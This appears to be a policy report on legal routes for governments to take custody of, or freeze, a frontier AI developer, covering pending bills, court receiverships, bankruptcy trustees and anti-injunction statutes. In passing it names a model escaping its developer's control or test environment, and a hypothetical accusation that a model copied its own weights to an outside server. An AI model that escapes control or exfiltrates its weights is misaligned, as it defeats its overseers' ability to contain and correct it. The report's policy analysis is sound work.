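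A government with half of Northmere's shares would profit if the next model succeeded, so it would have a reason to finish the training run. A custodian under a holding mandate, by contrast, would own nothing and would have orders to stop. The Cairo Review says the important questions are who holds the systems and who decides on their release. It expects American developers to stay private under tightening government control, with outright seizure as an option for a crisis.

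Opponents tend to treat all forms of government control as one idea. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalisation and "soft" equity stakes because officials would end up choosing which companies and technologies succeed. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that equity stakes could become "a vehicle for state control". David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, also opposes them (Ma, 2026).

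A holding mandate avoids part of Thierer's objection, since the custodian couldn't pick which technology to develop. But someone would still choose which company to freeze, and that choice could be worth billions to its competitors.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the powers the paper describes would put an outsider in charge of a company.

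Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, so it would be the easiest place to add custody as a condition. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest towards a freeze. It would let the government set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. A regulator could set a very low bound, though keeping it at zero for years would probably be challenged in court. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

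These orders would all depend on Northmere's existing managers. If the managers disobeyed, the government could seek fines or a court order, but it couldn't replace them with someone who would stop.

### What a danger trigger would measure

The most specific proposed trigger is in a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington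 block?* (2026) adds that a judge in Washington would decide whether to block a model.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. A further problem for custody is that the test covers release and use. Suppose evaluators think there is a 2 percent chance that Northmere's unfinished model will help someone kill 10,000 people within three years of its release. The expected toll is 200 deaths, four times the threshold. But the danger is hardly imminent while the model is still in training, and a 2 percent chance may not count as a foreseeable risk.

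A trigger for custody would have to apply earlier, and it could look at three kinds of evidence:

- **What the model can do.** Evaluators could test whether it can help make a biological weapon, break into well-defended networks, or do AI research without human help.
- **Whether the developer can control it.** Has the model escaped a test environment, and could a thief copy the weights?
- **How the developer has behaved.** Hiding a training run, refusing an evaluation and defying a halt order would all count, much as they do for banks.

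The first two should be enough for a temporary halt. The case for custody is much stronger with the third, because it shows that the government can't rely on the managers to obey. The third is also easier to prove, since a judge who can't assess a forecast about biological weapons can still tell whether a company kept training after an order to stop. The exception would be a developer that behaves well but can't secure its weights, because they could be stolen before any misconduct occurs.

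A false alarm would also do much more harm if the government took custody of the company. If the government wrongly halts a release for three weeks, Northmere loses some sales and goodwill, but if it wrongly takes over the company, the investors may leave for good.

Evaluations also need to happen early enough. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told Axios that a check just before release won't work well because companies are under too much pressure to launch quickly. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not a release is near. The government would also need enough skilled testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as the testing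 agency's capacity.

### Who should pull it

In June the decision went through whichever officials were available. Axios reported that Amazon took its concerns to the Treasury Secretary because the Secretary was already involved in the banks' use of Mythos.

The administration later considered an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded body that oversees US stockbrokers. According to Claims Journal, the plan would give AI companies and Wall Street a larger role in setting safety standards. That may be reasonable for standards, since the companies have much of the expertise. But it would be a bad way to decide on a seizure, because Northmere's competitors would help choose whether Northmere survives.

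Title II suggests a better arrangement. A technical agency that doesn't promote the AI industry could make the finding, and a cabinet secretary could decide whether to act on it. A judge would then have a few days to check whether the evidence supports the finding, and the training run would be halted in the meantime. The secretary should be able to order custody only if the agency has recommended it, so that a president who disliked Northmere's owners couldn't start the process alone.

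## Asking a court to appoint a receiver

A court-appointed receiver, unlike a bank receiver, could take over an AI developer without a new law from Congress. Lawyers call this an equity receivership, after equity, the branch of law that lets judges order people to do things, not just to pay damages. A judge can appoint the receiver within hours, but only after someone accuses the company of breaking the law.

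### From complaint to payout

Suppose the SEC suspects that a fund manager is paying old clients with new clients' money. It files a complaint in federal court accusing the manager of fraud, and asks for a receiver at the same time. Stenger Law's *Receivership Sourcebook* describes the receiver's appointment as "ancillary" to such a lawsuit, meaning that the receivership depends on the lawsuit.

If a warning would give the manager time to empty the accounts, the SEC can file in secret and ask for a hearing without the manager. Its lawyer has to certify in writing why the manager should get no notice. If the judge agrees, a temporary restraining order freezes the company's money, usually for up to 14 days unless the judge extends it.

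A separate order appoints the receiver and describes the job. In one current case, the receiver must "manage, control, operate, and maintain" the companies' estates, according to Gray Reed's *Tenth Quarterly Report* (2026). The job can also include stopping work. Law360's *Choosing Between An SEC Receivership And Bankruptcy* lists halting any ongoing misconduct among an SEC receiver's tasks.

The judge normally also stays other lawsuits against the company, so that one creditor can't take the assets ahead of the others. The receiver reports to the judge, often every quarter, and submits itemised bills. The SEC and others can object to the bills, and the estate pays those the judge approves.

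At the end, the receiver proposes a plan for distributing what is left. Judges often favour paying investors in proportion to their net losses, so someone who put in $100,000 and withdrew $40,000 would claim $60,000.

### What the agencies have to show

Congress has allowed the SEC to seek any equitable relief that is "appropriate or necessary for the benefit of investors", but the provision doesn't mention receivers. A Texas judge put companies owned by the businessman Timothy Barton into receivership. In his *Reply Brief* (2026) to the Supreme Court, Barton disputed that the provision authorised the receivership and argued that the SEC hadn't shown that a receiver was clearly necessary to protect an interest in property. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2026) treated the case as the narrower question of whether the judge had abused his discretion.

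Barton's second argument would matter more for AI. For a receivership, the federal appeals court that covers Texas requires a clear need to protect someone's interest in property, and proof that milder remedies wouldn't be enough. The danger that a model might help someone make a biological weapon is hard to describe as a threat to an interest in property.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can ask a federal judge to stop a company that is breaking, or is about to break, a law the agency enforces. The judge considers the FTC's chance of winning and the harm to each side. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which gives the agency this power, doesn't mention receivers, but judges have long appointed them under it.

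In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that section 13(b) doesn't let the FTC recover money for consumers. This weakened one of the main reasons for appointing a receiver, to preserve money for refunds. The FTC can still seek refunds under another section when a company breaks certain rules, such as those on telemarketing.

### Stanford Financial

Allen Stanford's offshore bank sold certificates of deposit and paid earlier buyers with money from later ones. The fraud totaled about $7.2 billion and affected roughly 18,000 investors, according to Insurance Journal's *Stanford Ponzi Scheme Recovery Tops $1 Billion With Help From Insurers* (2021). The SEC sued on February 16, 2009. The next day, the receiver's lawyer walked into Stanford's Houston offices with dozens of federal agents (Curriden, *Stanford Fraud Receiver Recovery Approaches $1 Billion*, 2021).

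Recovering the money took much longer. By October 2013 the receiver, Ralph Janvey, had recovered $234.9 million and spent about $124 million, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2013). Investors' first cheques came to less than a penny per dollar lost.

Most of the money came from banks that investors accused of helping Stanford. Five of them agreed in early 2023 to pay a total of $1.602 billion, three on the last working day before jury selection. Objections and appeals, including Stanford's own from prison, delayed payment for more than a year, according to the receiver's law firm, Baker Botts (2024).

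The receivership has recovered $2.8 billion, including more than $2.1 billion for investors. These figures come from Baker Botts' *Joint Reply Brief of Appellants* (2026), which asks for higher fees but says the SEC doesn't dispute the figures. Janvey and the 44 firms that worked for the receivership billed more than 540,000 hours, about 270 years of full-time work for one person.

The judge held back part of their fees over the years. They asked for about $43 million in supplemental fees and got $14.9 million in October 2025, and their appeal was still pending in June 2026, according to the Stanford Financial Group Examiner (2026), whom the judge appointed to look after investors' interests. Payments under the final distribution plan, worth more than $339 million, did not begin until spring 2026.

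So a receivership can last as long as an AI freeze might need to. But Northmere's investors would want the receivership to end, because the receiver would be holding back a working business. Stanford's receiver was mostly trying to recover money that was already gone, and investors wanted that work to continue.

### The DEBT Box case

The SEC's case against Digital Licensing, a cryptocurrency company that traded as DEBT Box, shows how badly a fast takeover can go wrong. The company sold software licences that were supposed to let buyers earn crypto assets. On July 26, 2023, the SEC filed a sealed complaint in Utah alleging that the company and its associates had defrauded investors of at least $49 million. It asked the court for an asset freeze and a receiver without telling the defendants.

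Judge Robert Shelby got the case the next day and held the hearing the day after that. He was ready to refuse. Courts in that part of the country require four things for an emergency order:

- The agency will probably win.
- Irreparable harm is likely without the order.
- That harm outweighs the harm to the defendants.
- The order won't damage the public interest.

The SEC's written application had argued for a looser test and hadn't addressed the last three.

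The SEC's lawyer offered to cover them immediately. After a break, the lawyer told Shelby that investigators had just reported that the defendants had closed around 33 bank accounts in the previous 48 hours. Shelby took this to mean that they were moving the money abroad at that moment. He froze the assets and appointed a receiver that day.

The defendants had closed no accounts in those 48 hours. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Digital Licensing et al* (2024) goes through the SEC's other evidence in detail, and much of it fell apart as well:

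| What the SEC told the judge | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| A marketing firm had closed its US accounts and taken out $720,000 | Its bank closed the accounts, and the money went to a credit union in Utah |
| The defendants were moving investors' money overseas | The last known transfer to the United Arab Emirates was in December 2022 |
| A founder said in a video that the company was moving there to escape the SEC | He was answering a viewer's question and said the rules in Abu Dhabi were clearer |
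| The defendants had blocked SEC investigators from their social media | The investigation was secret, and nothing suggested that they knew about it |

The SEC already had some of the records that contradicted it. Its accountant's exhibits showed where the $720,000 had gone and when the overseas transfers had stopped.

Shelby renewed the freeze several times, and nobody challenged it until September 12, more than six weeks after the hearing. When the defendants challenged it, their lawyers quickly found the errors. On October 6 Shelby lifted the freeze and ended the receivership, apart from a short handover. He said in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Digital Licensing et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, 2023) that the order should never have been issued, but stressed that he wasn't deciding whether the defendants had committed fraud.

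The SEC admitted that its lawyers had made inaccurate statements, failed to correct them, and presented inferences as facts, but it denied acting in bad faith. Shelby disagreed, and in March 2024 he found a "gross abuse of the power entrusted to it by Congress" and ordered the SEC to pay the legal costs of the freeze and the receivership. *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, 2024) awards a total of about $1.82 million, including $746,941.86 for ten weeks' work by the receiver and his team at discounted rates.

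That sum didn't cover lost business. According to Ballard Spahr's *Overreach and Misrepresentation* (2024), such an order immediately halts a company's business and panics its customers.

### How the same mistake could happen at Northmere

Shelby's mistake was about whether some bank accounts had closed, which anyone with the statements could check. An AI case would probably depend on a claim much harder to verify. For example, a government lawyer might tell a judge that Northmere's unfinished model tried to copy its own weights to an outside server the night before, when the large transfer in the computer logs was a scheduled backup. Few judges could tell the difference in an afternoon, and the only people who could explain the transfer would be the Northmere engineers whom the government had kept out of the hearing.

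The receiver might not know either. NAFER (2022), a receivers' association, lists as the first stress of the job that the receiver knows less about the company than the agency, the defendants and the employees do.

Northmere's lawyers would surely respond faster than DEBT Box's did, so a plain falsehood might go uncorrected for days instead of weeks. If correcting it took ten weeks, though, Northmere could spend about $1.6 billion on idle research computing, at $0.7 billion a month. An award of legal fees wouldn't recover that money or bring back investors who had left in the meantime.

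Judges could reduce the risk without giving up speed entirely. They could demand the raw logs, make the agency mark which claims are inferences, and have an independent engineer, bound to secrecy, at the first hearing. They could also start with an order that only pauses the training run and forbids anyone to move or delete the weights, then hear both sides before appointing a receiver. That would have been a sensible compromise in the DEBT Box case. With an AI firm, however, it leaves the managers in charge of the weights for a few more days, which is dangerous if the government doesn't trust them.

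### What could the government charge Northmere with?

No federal law in force in 2026 makes it illegal simply to train a model that might be dangerous. The government would have to find some other violation, and most of the possible ones involve lying.

The SEC could, for example, sue Northmere for securities fraud if it had told investors that its model passed a safety test the model had failed. The ban on securities fraud covers private companies as well as listed ones. But a receiver in that case would have to benefit investors, and Northmere's investors make money only if the research continues, so a judge might well let the receiver stop the lies and keep the training run going.

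The FTC could bring a similar case if Northmere had misled its customers. It can also act against "unfair" practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Unfairness is closer to the real worry than deception is, but the FTC would have to show that a model no consumer has used is likely to injure consumers.

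California's courts offer a more promising route. SB 53, a state law that took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents. The only penalty in the law itself is a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But California's unfair competition law lets judges appoint a receiver to stop unlawful business practices, and the state's attorney general could argue that violating SB 53 is such a practice. Northmere would reply that the legislature deliberately limited the penalty to fines, and a court might agree.

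An honest developer could avoid all these charges. Northmere could publish a frightening test result, follow its own plan exactly and keep training. Even if it had lied, it could correct the statement, pay a penalty and ask the judge to end the receivership. The judge can do so at any time, and would have little reason to continue it once the violation had stopped. A holding mandate in a court order would therefore be much less secure than one in a statute.

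A receiver makes more sense when a company has disobeyed the court. In 2006 a federal judge put medical care in California's prisons under a receiver to save lives, after the state had repeatedly failed to fix it and prisoners were dying needlessly. The receivership has lasted for many years. The defendant was a state government that had violated the Constitution, so a court would have to extend the precedent somewhat to apply it to a private AI firm.

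Still, it suggests how a receivership could support the halt orders that Congress is considering. If Northmere kept training after a lawful halt order, the government could ask a judge to enforce the order. If Northmere then defied the judge, the judge could appoint a receiver to carry it out. Because the violation would be the training run itself, the receiver's job would be to stop the run.

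## What a bankruptcy trustee would do with an AI firm

An honest AI developer could still end up under a custodian if it ran out of money. If Northmere's investors stopped covering its losses, it might be bankrupt within weeks, and the training run would probably stop for lack of funding. But a bankruptcy trustee's job would be to sell Northmere's assets, and the buyer could restart the run.

Large companies usually file under chapter 11, which rarely involves a trustee. If nobody will lend them enough to keep going, the case may turn into a chapter 7 liquidation, which always has a trustee.

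### Why the trustee has to sell

Six sections of the Bankruptcy Code would do most of the work:

| Section | What it does | At Northmere |
|---|---|---|
| 541 | Brings nearly all the company's property into the estate | The weights, code, research records and cash |
| 704 | Orders the trustee to turn the estate into money | A sale of the weights |
| 721 | Lets a judge allow the trustee to run the business for a limited period | Serving the public model until there is a buyer |
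| 365 | Lets the trustee keep useful contracts and reject others | Keeping the customers, dropping the research leases |
| 363 | Governs sales, including sales free of earlier claims | A buyer gets the weights without Northmere's debts |
| 554 | Lets the trustee abandon property that is worthless or a burden | Giving up a model that nobody wants |

The model weights would become part of the bankruptcy estate on the first day of the case, even if a law restricted their transfer, because section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code overrides such restrictions when property enters the estate.

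The trustee would then ask what the weights were worth. The Justice Department's Executive Office for United States Trustees, which oversees trustees, tells them in its chapter 7 handbook to "maximize and expedite" payments to creditors. If property appears valuable, the trustee must get control of it, which can mean changing the locks or hiring guards. This can be urgent with digital property. Someone drained the crypto exchange FTX's accounts within a day of its bankruptcy filing.

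After that, the trustee has little choice but to sell the model. Section 554 lets a trustee abandon property only if it is a burden or has very little value, and a model that a competitor would buy for $20 billion meets neither condition. If the trustee refused to sell, the creditors could ask the judge to replace the trustee. Refusing would also lower the trustee's maximum pay, which in chapter 7 depends on how much the estate pays out.

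Keeping the business open for a while would help the sale, and Section 721 allows it if it is in the estate's best interest and consistent with an orderly liquidation. Northmere would make a surplus without the training run, so the trustee would have a good case for continuing to serve the public model but not for continuing the run. So for the first few weeks, bankruptcy might look exactly like a freeze, but the trustee would still want to save the half-trained model in a form that would let a buyer resume training.

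The trustee would also decide which of the firm's contracts to keep and which to reject under section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code. Rejection resembles the FDIC's power to repudiate a failed bank's contracts, in that the other party gets a claim for damages and usually collects only part of it. In chapter 7, the trustee has 60 days to decide on most contracts, including equipment leases. Any of these the trustee hasn't kept by then count as rejected unless the judge allows more time.

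Finally, the trustee would invite bids and ask the judge to approve the best one. Judges mostly defer to the trustee's business judgement. The trustee could accept a slightly lower offer that is more likely to go through, but not a far lower one for the sake of safety.

### Who would bid

Rival developers and their suppliers would be the obvious bidders. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, points out that chipmakers and cloud companies are among the biggest investors in AI developers, which use the money to buy those companies' products. The same cloud company could therefore be Northmere's shareholder, supplier, creditor and highest bidder.

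Those ties also mean one failure could spread. If several developers went bankrupt together, each trustee would have fewer bidders and lower offers, and a government that wanted to lock the weights away might be able to afford them. Ramzanali, by contrast, wants Congress to turn stranded data centres into a public cloud after a crash and to continue AI research for public purposes.

Northmere's lenders could bid by cancelling its debt to them instead of paying cash. Its founders could also bid, since bankruptcy law allows former managers to buy the business back if the sale is fair. A custodian might therefore spend months taking a model away from its developers and then sell it back to them.

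### What does an AI company own?

Hardly anyone has tried to sell a large AI developer in bankruptcy. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) found "virtually no" cases that show how courts would handle AI assets. The best-known case that might have shown this was the bankruptcy of Builder.ai, a start-up that promised to use AI to build apps for its customers. The case began in Delaware in June 2025, but it was mostly about alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about the technology, so it settled little about who owns a model.

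The law firm expects disputes over ownership because AI systems mix a company's own code and data with material it has licensed from others. Suppose Northmere trains its models with another company's software under a non-exclusive licence, which lets the owner license the same software to others. Bankruptcy law overrides most terms that restrict the transfer of a contract, but courts have held that this override may not apply to non-exclusive licences of intellectual property.

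Keeping such a licence can be just as hard as selling it. In Delaware, where many large companies file, courts don't let a bankrupt company keep a licence that it couldn't legally transfer, even if it doesn't plan to. Courts in Texas and Massachusetts look at whether the company actually intends to transfer the licence. Northmere's choice of court might therefore determine whether the trustee had a working training system to sell or only some of its parts.

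Copyright in the weights is uncertain too, because US law protects what people create, and purely machine-made work may not qualify. The Bankruptcy Code also counts trade secrets as intellectual property. Weights that Northmere had kept secret might well qualify as trade secrets, but each bidder who inspected them closely before the auction would make them harder to keep secret.

All this could lower the price or delay the sale, but it wouldn't change the trustee's instructions. A buyer who already had good training software might want the weights even without a licence to use Northmere's.

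### What could block a sale

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against a company. Congress made an exception, known as the police-power exception, for governments enforcing safety, environmental and consumer laws. If a regulator had lawfully ordered Northmere to stop a training run, the regulator could keep enforcing that order against the trustee. But the exception only helps if there is a law to enforce, and it doesn't let a government collect money ahead of other creditors.

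A foreign buyer could also face a national security review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, and the President could block the purchase. When the battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, a Chinese company won the auction for most of the business. The committee cleared the deal, and A123's military contracts went to an American buyer. Such a review could keep Northmere's weights away from a foreign rival, but it wouldn't apply to an American one.

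The 2025 sale of the genetic-testing company 23andMe in chapter 11 was a serious test of privacy law. The company held DNA data on about 13 million customers, and hackers had obtained personal data on roughly 7 million in 2023. According to *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, bidding opened at $52 million and the drug company Regeneron won with $256 million. TTAM, a non-profit headed by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million, and Regeneron dropped out.

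More than 30 states objected to 23andMe's bankruptcy sale, and five were still fighting it at the end. Their laws required genetic-testing companies to get each customer's express consent before transferring genetic data. 23andMe argued that bankruptcy law overrode those rules because its privacy policy had warned customers that it might sell their data.

Judge Brian Walsh rejected that argument. Bankrupt companies have to obey general restrictions on selling things like firearms and human organs, and he found no sign that Congress had meant to exempt personal data. By the same reasoning, a law against transferring dangerous model weights should bind a bankruptcy trustee.

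The states lost anyway because 23andMe had arranged to move the data into a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh decided that the first step didn't count as giving the data to an outsider under the laws, and that the second was a change of owner, which the laws didn't cover. Northmere's trustee could likewise try to put the weights into a new company and sell its shares. To prevent this, a ban on selling weights would need to cover the sale of any company that holds them.

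The case also produced a proposal that looks rather like a holding mandate. Neil Richards, a law professor who served as the court's privacy ombudsman, suggested letting the buyer take control of the data but not use it until the customers consented. Walsh thought the parties would avoid such a condition by transferring the whole company through a reorganisation plan, which needed no consent. That would cost about $20 million more, and customers would lose some extra privacy protections that TTAM had promised.

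Credit Slips' *The 23andMe Court Got It Right; Is that Wrong?* (2025) accepted that the ombudsman's restrictions might have served the public, but argued that Walsh had to apply the law Congress had given him. A judge asked to reject Northmere's highest bidder on safety grounds could refuse for much the same reason.

California appealed. The district judge doubted both its right to sue and its reading of the privacy law, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal*. The federal appeals court then refused to stop the sale, which closed that July (Paul, Weiss' *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*).

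Customers who disliked the deal could at least delete their accounts, and about 1.9 million did so during the case, but people worried about Northmere's model would have no similar option.

### The contaminated oil

Trustees can't sell everything. When they abandon property, it leaves the estate, and control normally returns to whoever had a right to possess it before, often the bankrupt company. Abandonment can be dangerous, as the Quanta Resources case showed.

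Quanta processed waste oil at two sites, in New York City and in Edgewater, New Jersey. In June 1981 New Jersey officials found that it had accepted more than 400,000 gallons of oil contaminated with PCBs, highly toxic chemicals that can cause cancer. Quanta's permit prohibited this, and the officials ordered it to stop operating at Edgewater. The company filed for bankruptcy in October, a day before the state ordered a clean-up, and went into liquidation the following month.

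Investigators then found more than 70,000 gallons of contaminated oil in leaking containers at the New York site. The trustee, Thomas O'Neill, couldn't sell the site, and its mortgages exceeded its value even before clean-up costs, so he asked to abandon it. The city and state objected, but the bankruptcy judge allowed it, reasoning that they were better placed than the creditors to protect the public.

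O'Neill removed the 24-hour guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York had to spend about $2.5 million cleaning up the site, but left the polluted subsoil in place. The bankruptcy judge later let O'Neill abandon the oil in New Jersey as well, although the state argued that the estate had enough money to protect the public.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986) that the bankruptcy judge shouldn't have let the trustee, O'Neill, abandon hazardous property. Justice Powell wrote that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law that is "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from identified hazards". A judge must set conditions that adequately protect the public before allowing the abandonment. Powell noted that O'Neill wasn't even required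 to put up fences or seal the tanks, and that withdrawing the guards had made an existing danger worse.

A footnote described the exception as narrow and excluded "speculative or indeterminate" future violations. The exception applies only to laws that protect people from imminent and identifiable harm.

The majority relied partly on another federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 959(b), which requires trustees and receivers to manage property according to state law. Powell admitted that the statute didn't directly cover abandonment, but he thought it showed that Congress hadn't meant trustees to ignore state law. Walsh later held that it doesn't govern a sale like 23andMe's either. The statute would matter at Northmere mainly while the trustee was still serving the public model.

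Powell also cited *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), in which the Court had said that anyone in possession of a toxic site must obey the state's environmental laws. Ohio had ordered William Kovacs, who ran a waste company, to clean up a site. When he didn't, the state had a receiver take it over and later tried to make Kovacs pay. The justices decided that with the receiver in possession, Ohio wanted only money from Kovacs, and bankruptcy could wipe out that debt. Likewise, if a state custodian took Northmere's weights and billed the company for guarding them, the government might become just another creditor.

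Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in *Midlantic*, thought the majority had invented its exception from three isolated cases. He argued that the states were also trying to protect their own budgets by making creditors pay for the clean-up. He thought it would normally be enough for a trustee to warn the authorities before abandoning a site, though he might make an exception for an emergency that only the trustee could guard against. The federal government had given the example of a trustee abandoning dynamite that sat on a furnace in a school basement.

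Judges have since disagreed about how much danger is needed to block abandonment. A few early decisions required trustees to comply fully with environmental law before abandoning property. According to Lane Powell's *Exide Bankruptcy Highlights Limitations on Environmental Exception for Abandonment*, various courts have instead followed the footnote and refused abandonment only when there is an imminent, identifiable harm and the trustee would break a law meant to protect the public.

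### Exide's battery plant

The narrower reading determined what happened to a battery-recycling plant in Vernon, California. Its owner, Exide Technologies, closed the plant in 2015 and left the site heavily contaminated with lead. Exide went bankrupt in May 2020, for the third time in two decades, and planned to sell its businesses and shut down.

Exide, its lenders and the environmental agencies negotiated a settlement to put the Vernon plant and sixteen other contaminated sites into trusts, but then the California governor's office pulled out. Exide gave the state's toxic-substances agency a choice between joining a trust for Vernon and having the site abandoned.

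In October the bankruptcy judge approved abandonment as one of those options. He accepted that the lead was dangerous but found no imminent threat. The worst contamination was inside a tent-like enclosure that contractors inspected every day, and the engineer on site testified that it would stay safe even if nobody visited for two weeks. The California agency "strongly objected" (DTSC, *Exide Technologies, LLC Bankruptcy Proceedings*, 2020). It later pointed out that the enclosure had failed several times during the bankruptcy and that there was lead outside it too.

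Exide never abandoned the plant. The agency failed to get the plan put on hold, signed the agreement, and let the site pass to a trust on October 26. It continued its appeal, arguing that abandonment should never have been an option and that the alternative, a trust, had too little money.

Andrews (2021) rejected the appeal in *In re Exide Holdings, Inc*. The plan came with about $26 million that Exide had set aside for Vernon well before the settlement, plus $2.6 million from the settlement. Andrews thought this made the case very different from Quanta's, where the trustee had taken almost no precautions. The agency wanted another $43 million, but Exide had no money to spare and a court couldn't make its lenders contribute.

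### Are model weights like contaminated oil?

*Midlantic* would first require a law that identifies the hazard. PCBs clearly met that test, since Quanta's permit banned them. No US law in force in 2026 lists model weights as a dangerous substance or sets general rules for storing them. California's SB 53 comes closest, because it requires large developers to follow a safety plan that covers how they protect unreleased weights from theft. If Northmere's trustee dismissed the security staff and abandoned the unfinished model, the state could argue that this broke a law meant to protect the public.

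The trustee's lawyers would have some good answers. The plan is a set of promises Northmere wrote for itself, and SB 53 applies to developers, which Northmere might no longer be. They would also say that any harm is speculative, because weights on a disk don't leak and do nothing until somebody runs them.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because some of the danger at Quanta's sites also came from other people. Powell mentioned the guards who had kept out vandals. A government would still need evidence of what a thief could do with the model. A general fear that it could be useful to terrorists one day probably wouldn't be enough, but a test showing that it could break into hospital networks, together with signs that hackers were already trying to steal it, might be.

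Even Rehnquist's narrower exception might apply. New York could send its own guards and fire engines to an oil depot, but it couldn't easily protect files on a rented server if only the trustee had the passwords. Under the trustees' handbook, a trustee should consult the authorities before abandoning hazardous property that has no value, but no agency has the job of collecting unwanted model weights, so it is unclear whom the trustee would warn.

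Requiring the trustee to delete the model's weights would be a reasonable condition for a court to impose if nobody wanted to buy the model, since deletion would cost almost nothing, unlike cleaning up oil. If someone did want to buy it, the trustee would object to deletion on behalf of the creditors. Lenders who had accepted the weights as security might also demand compensation for the loss of their property, a problem that a dissenting judge raised in the Quanta case before it reached the Supreme Court. Other courts may also have ordered the company to preserve the model as evidence.

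*Midlantic* restricts how a trustee can abandon property, so it doesn't help with the more likely problem, that somebody wants to buy dangerous weights. A trustee with a $20 billion offer has no wish to abandon them. Someone would have to enforce a separate law against the sale, and the 23andMe case suggests that this law would have to be very carefully worded.

If Congress only banned the sale of Northmere's weights, they would become worthless to the creditors, and the trustee would have a reason to abandon them. Without a *Midlantic* condition, control could go back to Northmere, which would have no money and perhaps a few of its old managers. Congress should therefore also specify who must keep the weights.

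### When the money runs out

Guarding a model is much cheaper than training one, but somebody has to keep paying for it. Suppose secure storage and a small team cost $3 million a month, and the bankrupt firm's estate has $60 million that isn't pledged to secured lenders. That would pay for 20 months. The model could remain dangerous for far longer, and creditors would want the money paid out well before then.

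In *Midlantic*, New York asked to have its $2.5 million treated as an expense of running the bankruptcy, which would have put it ahead of ordinary creditors, but the justices didn't rule on the request. Later courts have often given this priority to the cost of removing an immediate danger, but it doesn't help much when the estate is empty or when lenders have first claim on nearly everything in it.

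Closing the case can also end the protection. Property that the company listed and the trustee never dealt with normally counts as abandoned once the case closes, unless the judge orders otherwise. A trustee who kept the weights safe for a year could therefore undo that work by closing the case without finding them a permanent custodian.

The money Exide had set aside is a better model. A licensing law could require AI developers, while they were solvent, to put money for guarding their weights into a separate trust that other creditors couldn't reach. At $3 million a month, ten years of guarding would cost $360 million, or about 11 days of Northmere's revenue. A company with paying customers could afford that, but would find it almost impossible to raise the money after it had failed.

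Someone would still have to watch how the trust raised money later, and a trust for model weights would need a rule against selling them. The Vernon trust had about $29 million, which its trustee expected to last until the end of 2022, and one of the trustee's ideas for raising more was to sell the property. That makes sense for land that a buyer can clean up and reuse.

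## Keeping a takeover in force when the owners sue

Northmere's owners would probably sue within a day of a takeover. If a judge suspended the takeover during the case, Northmere might finish its training run before a court ruled on whether the takeover was legal. Congress has largely prevented such suspensions for banks, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac by forbidding judges to interfere with the custodian. Owners can still sue, but mostly for money.

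### Two clauses that keep judges out

The older of the two clauses, section 1821(j) of title 12 of the U.S. Code, protects the FDIC. Under it, "no court may take any action" that would block or interfere with the FDIC's work as conservator or receiver, unless the FDIC's board asks for it or the section makes an exception. Section 4617(f) protects FHFA in nearly the same words. According to *Telematics International Inc v. Nemlc Leasing Corporation*, a 1992 appeals decision, Congress wanted the FDIC to move quickly to preserve a failed bank's assets. People with claims against the bank got an administrative process instead.

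Wood (2018), in *Roberts v. Federal Housing Finance Agency*, set out the test for the federal appeals court in Chicago. The clause applies only if the agency is using powers that the statute gives it and is acting as conservator or receiver, not in some other role. If it meets both conditions, a judge can't step in, even if the agency has made a bad business decision.

A dispute over Colonial Bank in Alabama shows how strong the clause is. In August 2009 a federal judge ordered Colonial not to sell or move certain loans that Bank of America was trying to recover. The next day the state's banking regulator appointed the FDIC as Colonial's receiver, and a week later the FDIC asked the judge to lift the order. The judge issued a longer-lasting injunction, but the appeals court threw it out in *Bank of America National Ass'n v. Colonial Bank* (2010). The court read the clause as protecting a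 receiver even when the receiver breaks some rules. So if one of Northmere's lenders got a court order over the weights on Thursday and the government took over under a similar law on Friday, the order probably wouldn't bind the custodian.

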